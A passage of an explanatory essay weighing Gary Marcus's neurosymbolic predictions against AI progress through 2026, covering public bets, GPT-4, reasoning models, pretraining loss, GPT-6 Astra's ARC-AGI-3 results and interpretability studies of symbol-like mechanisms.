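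Alexander gave a 40% chance that human-level AI would arrive without any further paradigm shift, and a 66% chance that it would come from deep learning without researchers deliberately adding the kind of symbolic machinery Marcus wanted. Marcus gave a 90% chance that AI needed a paradigm shift and an 80% chance that it would have to include symbol manipulation. He said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a future GPT-10 that was just a bigger GPT-3 could answer subtle questions about the characters in whole novels and films. This was a more concrete test of pure scaling than any in the 2020 paper.

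*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) is an exchange between Pinker and the computer scientist Aaronson. Pinker said that whether people think as GPT-3 does is a separate question from whether scaling is the way to build better AI. He doubted that larger models would stop making blunders like GPT-3's. Aaronson replied that nobody knew whether scaling was the way to build better AI, but that the answer would be much clearer by the end of the decade.

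### The image bet

Alexander did make a bet in June 2022, with a reader called Vitor. The bet was about compositionality, the ability to combine parts in the way a description specifies. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 was poor at this. Given a prompt for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. In Marcus's terms, this is a failure to bind a property to the right individual.

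Alexander and Vitor agreed on five prompts, including the fox, a cat in a top hat and a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win $100 if, by June 2025, an image model could get at least three of the five right in every detail, with ten attempts at each. Three months after making the bet, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022), he claimed he had won with Google's Imagen. He had replaced the people in the prompts with robots because Imagen would not draw people.

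Surge AI, a company that hires people to evaluate AI output, asked ten of its workers to judge the pictures. Only the cat clearly passed. The workers split evenly over whether the llama had a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot in another picture looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim. Forecasters still expected him to win soon. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90%, but the best model Surge tested in January 2024 got only two of the five right.

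By June 1, 2025, GPT-4o had gotten all five right. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) reports that the agreed judge, the writer Gwern, accepted the result. Vitor had expected this to require an AI roughly as capable as a person, so his prediction failed. The result is less useful as a test of scale, because GPT-4o differs from DALL-E 2 in more than size. DALL-E 2 gradually refined random noise into a picture, while GPT-4o produces images as part of a language model.

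In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but not that AI had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, and a company could train a model on similar pictures. He asked GPT-4o to draw a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. In his first attempt the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel, and three more attempts produced similar errors. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander's own post included a more complicated prompt that GPT-4o could not get quite right. Their disagreement was again mainly about what the failures meant.

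### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Marcus's most famous essay of this period, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, appeared in Nautilus in 2022, three months before the exchange with Alexander. It argues that deep learning works best when stakes are low and rough answers will do, and that the field "may already be" running into the limits of scaling. These claims are more cautious than the title, which suggests that progress was about to stop.

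Marcus now answered Kaplan and colleagues directly. Their laws concern word prediction, which he did not consider a measure of comprehension. He wrote that the laws are also only observed trends and could end, much as Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, had arguably slowed. He cited research from DeepMind and elsewhere on models larger than GPT-3, in which the benefits of scale had started to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

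He then gave four reasons to prefer hybrids. Much of the world's knowledge exists mainly in symbolic form, neural networks were still unreliable at arithmetic, symbols were better suited to complex reasoning and formal verification, and it was hard to find out why a network had given a particular answer. His new evidence came from NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a different map each time. In a competition in late 2021, a purely symbolic program beat the best deep learning entries by a score of three to one. Marcus suspected that the networks did badly because memorized sequences of moves are no use in a new dungeon. But NetHack is a closed domain, like Go, and it draws its world in text characters, so the symbolic program did not have to interpret images.

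Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly ridiculed the essay a month later, after the release of DALL-E 2. LeCun had often clashed with Marcus but agreed that scale alone was unlikely to be enough. BIG-bench, a 2022 study with 442 authors, found that larger models improved on some tasks and not on others, and Marcus later clarified that by the wall he meant the tasks without improvement. This definition is easier to defend than the essay's title, but under it any task on which models are stuck could count as a wall, however fast they improve elsewhere.

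### GPT-4

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a year after the essay. According to OpenAI's technical report, it scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. On WinoGrande, a test that requires common sense to resolve ambiguous sentences, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 87.5%. OpenAI had also predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The trend Kaplan and colleagues had described evidently still held, so Marcus's warning that it might end had not yet come true. But OpenAI acknowledged in the same report that GPT-4 was not fully reliable, and that it still made up facts and made errors in reasoning.

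Marcus assessed his essay in March 2024, in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He listed GPT-4 as an example of "obvious and immense progress" and said he would soften the title slightly. Otherwise he considered the essay "right on the money", because errors and invented facts remained common. His verdict is fair on reliability but less convincing on understanding, because he marked the claim that machines were far from genuinely understanding language as "still true" without naming a test that could have shown otherwise.

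GPT-4 partly bore out Marcus's 2020 forecast that systems without detailed internal models would "forever resemble GPT-2". It was still undependable, as he had predicted, but it could pass the bar exam and resembled GPT-2 in little else. He also expected many people to wonder "within a few years" why deep learning had avoided symbols, but this had not clearly happened. Four years after the paper, he still listed the promise of the neurosymbolic approach as "pending".

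The forecast about data is harder to judge, because OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, architecture, training data or training method. The company did report that tuning on human feedback had barely changed the model's exam results, so most of that ability must have come from the initial training. But better data or a better design may have improved the initial training, as well as greater size. Without those details, nobody outside OpenAI could have confirmed the condition in Marcus's proposed bet, that GPT-4 would be basically the same architecture with more data. Outside researchers also could not test his claims about variables and internal records, because they could not inspect the model's weights.

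### Five tasks for 2029

Marcus had meanwhile proposed a test that depends only on what a system can do. In 2022, after Elon Musk predicted human-level AI by 2029, Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Marcus listed five tasks he predicted AI would be unable to do in 2029, and Musk would win if AI could do at least three. Other people added money until the stake reached $500,000, but Musk never accepted. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) reports that Musk also did not respond to two later offers of a million dollars.

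In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system must do all three, which makes the bet harder for the AI side to win. This condition was reasonable for a bet about general intelligence, but it was not in the original letter. Four of the tasks reappear in a later bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Because Musk never accepted, no one has appointed judges for the five tasks, and their status in late 2026 is a matter of interpretation.

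| Task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on | Models can describe video and discuss characters; the dispute is over accuracy |
| Read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot and motives, beyond the literal text | Models can read whole novels; the dispute is over "reliably" |
| Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen | Probably the furthest from success, since it also needs a capable robot |
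| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description | Length is no longer the main obstacle, but "bug-free" is a very strict standard |
| Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Models can translate many proofs; "arbitrary" leaves little room for failure |

Progress in software and mathematics has been especially fast. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecast for software made in mid-January already looked too low by early March. But that forecast concerned the length of task at which models succeed half the time, which is far below the standard of bug-free code. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (2024), made the mathematical task easier to judge by narrowing it to 20 papers that rely on results already in formal libraries, or on a limited amount of further reading,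 and requiring success on all 20.

Forecasters on Metaculus have put the chance that AI will do more than two of the five tasks before 2030 at 96%, with 99% for the novel and 90% for the proofs. If they are right, Marcus will have lost on the terms of his original letter. That alone would not vindicate pure scaling, because any kind of AI can win under those terms, including a neurosymbolic hybrid.

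## Reasoning models, tools and agents, 2024 to 2026

After GPT-4, AI companies changed much more than the size of their models. They kept improving pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. They added a large second stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems. They also built harnesses, the ordinary software around a model that runs its tools, stores its notes and feeds results back to it. Gains from size alone would support pure scaling, while gains from symbolic tools would support Marcus. Reinforcement learning fits neither view neatly, because it changes the method without adding a symbolic component.

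### What drove the progress

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first prominent reasoning model. To train such a model, developers give it a problem with a checkable answer, such as a sum or a programming task, and let it write out intermediate steps. A program checks the result, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Over many problems, the model learns to work for longer, try alternatives and correct its mistakes.

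Two companies published figures in late 2026 that help to separate this stage from pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's figures. Jared Kaplan led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. His article also compares loss with a capability score that combines many benchmarks. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, gives these numbers for OpenAI:

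| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored much lower. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what happened after pretraining.

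The timing also fits, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near doubling in the rate of progress to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread continued since, points out that this speed-up happened at OpenAI. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, perhaps because the company adopted large-scale reasoning training later.

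Pretraining then started to improve quickly again. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. GPT-6.2 Astra reached a loss of 0.761, which means its base model typically gave the correct next piece of code about a 47% chance, compared with about 40% for GPT-4o's. Capability scores did not accelerate as much.

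Pachocki argues that the other methods mostly use intelligence that pretraining creates. Raschka (2026) similarly writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining supplies knowledge, later training gives the model access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it. This is plausible, so the table's division of credit is inexact. For example, reinforcement learning greatly improved GPT-4o's base model, but it might have done little for GPT-2.

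Pretraining can also improve without getting larger. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that led the field, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. He credits most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress, or better methods that get more from the same computation. That counts against pure scaling, the view that gains in capability will come from increasing size.

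Scale still mattered. 10²⁶ operations is more than 300 times the roughly 3 × 10²³ used for GPT-3, and a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have exceeded 10²⁶. Kaplan also considers computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. His account does not favor hybrids either, because a better optimizer or cleaner training text counts as algorithmic progress, and neither puts variables or rules into the model.

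### Marcus's claim of vindication

More than a year before these figures appeared, Marcus had declared that scaling had stalled. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) argued that adding pretraining data and computation had not stopped models from inventing facts or making reasoning errors. His main evidence was a chart from the launch of Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk said had used 100 times the computation of Grok 2. The chart showed scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Scores rose sharply with tools, but without them each increase in training brought a smaller gain.

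The tools matter to Marcus because they are symbolic. When o3 writes and runs a Python program, the interpreter binds variables and applies operations as any classical program does. Marcus quoted François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, who regards a language model combined with a code interpreter as obviously neurosymbolic. He also cited a study by Apple researchers in which reasoning models, working without code, failed to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, with eight rings. Another group got much better results by letting models write a program.

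Marcus's evidence for tools is better than his evidence for a stall. He admitted that the units of computation on the Grok chart were unclear, and OpenAI's pretraining began to improve much faster within a year of his essay. But the comparison with and without tools uses the same model, so it shows that symbolic software can add something to a network.

Whether this vindicates the 2020 paper depends on what counts as a hybrid. Marcus already counted OpenAI's robot hand in 2020, which combined a neural network with a conventional program, so he has not invented a new definition to suit events. But he now suspects that GPT-4 was not a pure language model, because its safety guardrails may have included symbolic filters. If a filter is enough to make a system a hybrid, nearly every commercial AI product is one, and the forecast that robust systems will be hybrids can hardly fail.

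Sutton has not changed his mind either. Scientific American quotes him as saying that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". In his 2019 essay, he warned against building in what people know about a problem, and a Python interpreter contains no knowledge of the Tower of Hanoi or of exam questions. The network learns when to write a program, and what to put in it, from data and rewards. On this view, a general learning method with access to a computer would be expected to use tools.

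Marcus replies, correctly, that developers built in the connection to the interpreter, but this is a small part of what he proposed. The leading language models did not get their common sense from a database of axioms like the ones for containers, and no one gave them innate frameworks for time, space and causality. The first of his four steps has loosely come about, while developers have mostly pursued knowledge and reasoning through training. Marcus has since denied on X that he sees the use of harnesses as a failure. He called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the biggest advance since the language model.

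### Two Olympiads

If symbolic tools were the main source of progress, systems should do worse without them. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each, allows a rough comparison of systems with and without such tools.

In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 paired a language model with a symbolic engine that deduces geometric facts. People first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. Together the systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) contrasted them with chatbot-style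 generative AI, which he expected to "soon flame out".

A year later, DeepMind entered a version of its Gemini language model. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the students' time limit of four and a half hours per session. It solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. An experimental OpenAI model got the same score without any tools.

The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the problems were different and DeepMind had another year to improve its methods. Formal tools could also have helped produce training data for the later system. But that system scored higher without using them during the contest. Their remaining advantage is certainty, because Lean can verify a formal proof automatically, while human graders had to read the English proofs.

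### GPT-6 Astra and its notes

The strongest evidence for Marcus came from ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a route to it. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models of early 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

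ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference between the two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows too long. At the same "max" reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter, and the adapter run cost a third less.

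This gap of 36 points is weak evidence for neurosymbolic design, even though a harness is conventional software. The adapter mainly prevents the model from losing its earlier thinking, and does not work out the rules of a game or search for a solution. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes the same loss in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to figure out the game again after every action.

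Astra's notes are more relevant to Marcus's argument. In one game with extending and rotating parts, it recorded the level and a hub's orientation as "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", then listed the lengths of the moving parts. It wrote plans in the same shorthand. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" gives two operations, the parts they apply to and the target lengths. In another game it recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player faced and that the player was carrying nothing.

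These notes closely resemble what Marcus called a cognitive model, because they record individual things and their changing properties, and Astra updates them as it plays. With the adapter, Astra at its max setting also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. In a third harness, where it could run code, Astra wrote a maze solver and then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols.

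Marcus (2026) responded in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on September 3, the same day as ARC Prize's analysis. He found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly created and manipulated symbolic world models. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also regretted that OpenAI had revealed so little about how Astra works.

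Marcus's satisfaction is justified with regard to the usefulness of such models. Astra's notes lend less support to his advice on how to get them, because the network invented the notation itself. Beam AI reports a similar observation from Chollet, that this kind of modeling used to require elaborate scaffolding outside the model. ARC Prize also cautions that the games are deterministic and closed-ended. Marcus had dismissed success at Go as evidence about common sense for much the same reason, so to be consistent he should discount Astra's success somewhat too.

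### Looking inside the networks

Astra's visible notes do not show how the network produces them. In 2020, Marcus proposed a mapping test to determine whether a working system's internal parts correspond to variables, instances, bindings and operations. Researchers can try this test on open models, whose weights anyone can inspect.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested models on the ABA and ABB patterns from the infant study. They gave a model two complete examples made of arbitrary pieces of text, then the first two items of a third, and the model had to supply the last item. They studied 13 open models from four families and looked for the attention heads responsible for completing the pattern. A Transformer has many attention heads, each of which moves particular information between positions.

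They found three groups of heads, which act in order:

1. Heads in the early layers compare the items and label each by its role in the pattern, A or B.
2. Heads in the middle layers use the examples to predict which role comes next.
3. Heads in the later layers look up the item that currently has that role and produce it as the answer.

The researchers copied activity from one prompt into another to show that the early and middle heads deal with roles. In an ABA prompt that ends with "x y", the answer is x, the A item. An ABB prompt that ends with "y x" also has the answer x, but there x is the B item. If a head carries only the word x, copying its activity from the second prompt into the first should change nothing. If it carries the role B, the answer to the first prompt should switch to y. The researchers found heads that switched the answer to y.

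The result fits Marcus's terms well. The roles act as variables, the words are their instances, and the last group of heads retrieves the word bound to a role. Marcus could fairly count this as a success for symbol manipulation. It is at least as much support for Bengio, who had expected that networks could learn such computation without a separate symbolic module. The task uses only three-item patterns, though, and a model may use a different mechanism to follow a novel.

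A second study had a much less favorable result. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter Transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. It predicted planets' positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the square of the distance between them.

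They trained the network a little further to predict forces, then used a program to search for a formula that fit its predictions. If the network had organized its knowledge around Newton's law, it should have extended the law easily to the new task. Instead, the program found a different meaningless formula for each sample of solar systems. The researchers also gave the reasoning model o3 and two of its competitors some of the forces as examples, and none of the three applied Newton's law to the rest.

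The orbit network is small and learned only from coordinates, so its failure does not prove that larger models lack such laws. It does show that near-perfect prediction can come from shortcuts that work only for the original task, which supports Marcus's reply to Sutskever that predicting well is not the same as understanding. Together, the two studies suggest that the result of the mapping test varies by task, even for the same kind of network. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the test on Astra without access to its weights.

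### The bet on the end of 2027

In December 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The outcome does not depend on these questions about mechanisms. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000, so he needed to be about 91% confident of winning to expect to break even.

Four of the tasks are the ones on films, novels, bug-free code and mathematical proofs from the offer to Musk. The others are to:

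- write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts;
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases;
- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar;
- make scientific discoveries that change a field and are worthy of a Nobel Prize.

The last three tasks must be done with little or no human help. Brundage needs at least one of them to reach eight, even if AI does all the others. Judges chosen by both men will decide, and they may credit a system with a task that nobody has attempted if it could do the task at a modest cost. The guideline is a million dollars of computation and ten person-weeks of work per task. Some tailoring is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

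In his September 2026 post on Astra, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. Later results make that claim harder to maintain for scientific discovery. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November, as did OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which the mathematician Gil Kalai described in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026). In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but the terms require only work of that caliber. The judges would still have to decide how much people contributed and whether solving a famous problem changes a field.

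These theorems do not settle the task on proofs, even though Lean has checked the Hirsch and Poincaré results, because producing a new proof in Lean is different from translating 20 published papers that somebody else has picked. According to a headline from Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Google DeepMind has used AI to formalize thousands of scientific papers, which is closer to the task. That makes success look likely, but many other attempts may have failed, and the bet requires 20 out of 20.

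AI systems are also closer to completing the video-game task than they were. Besides Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. Both are turn-based, however, and "almost any new video game" would include fast action games. For the biographies and the legal briefs, even one good example would not be enough, because the judges have to decide whether a system can be trusted not to invent anything.
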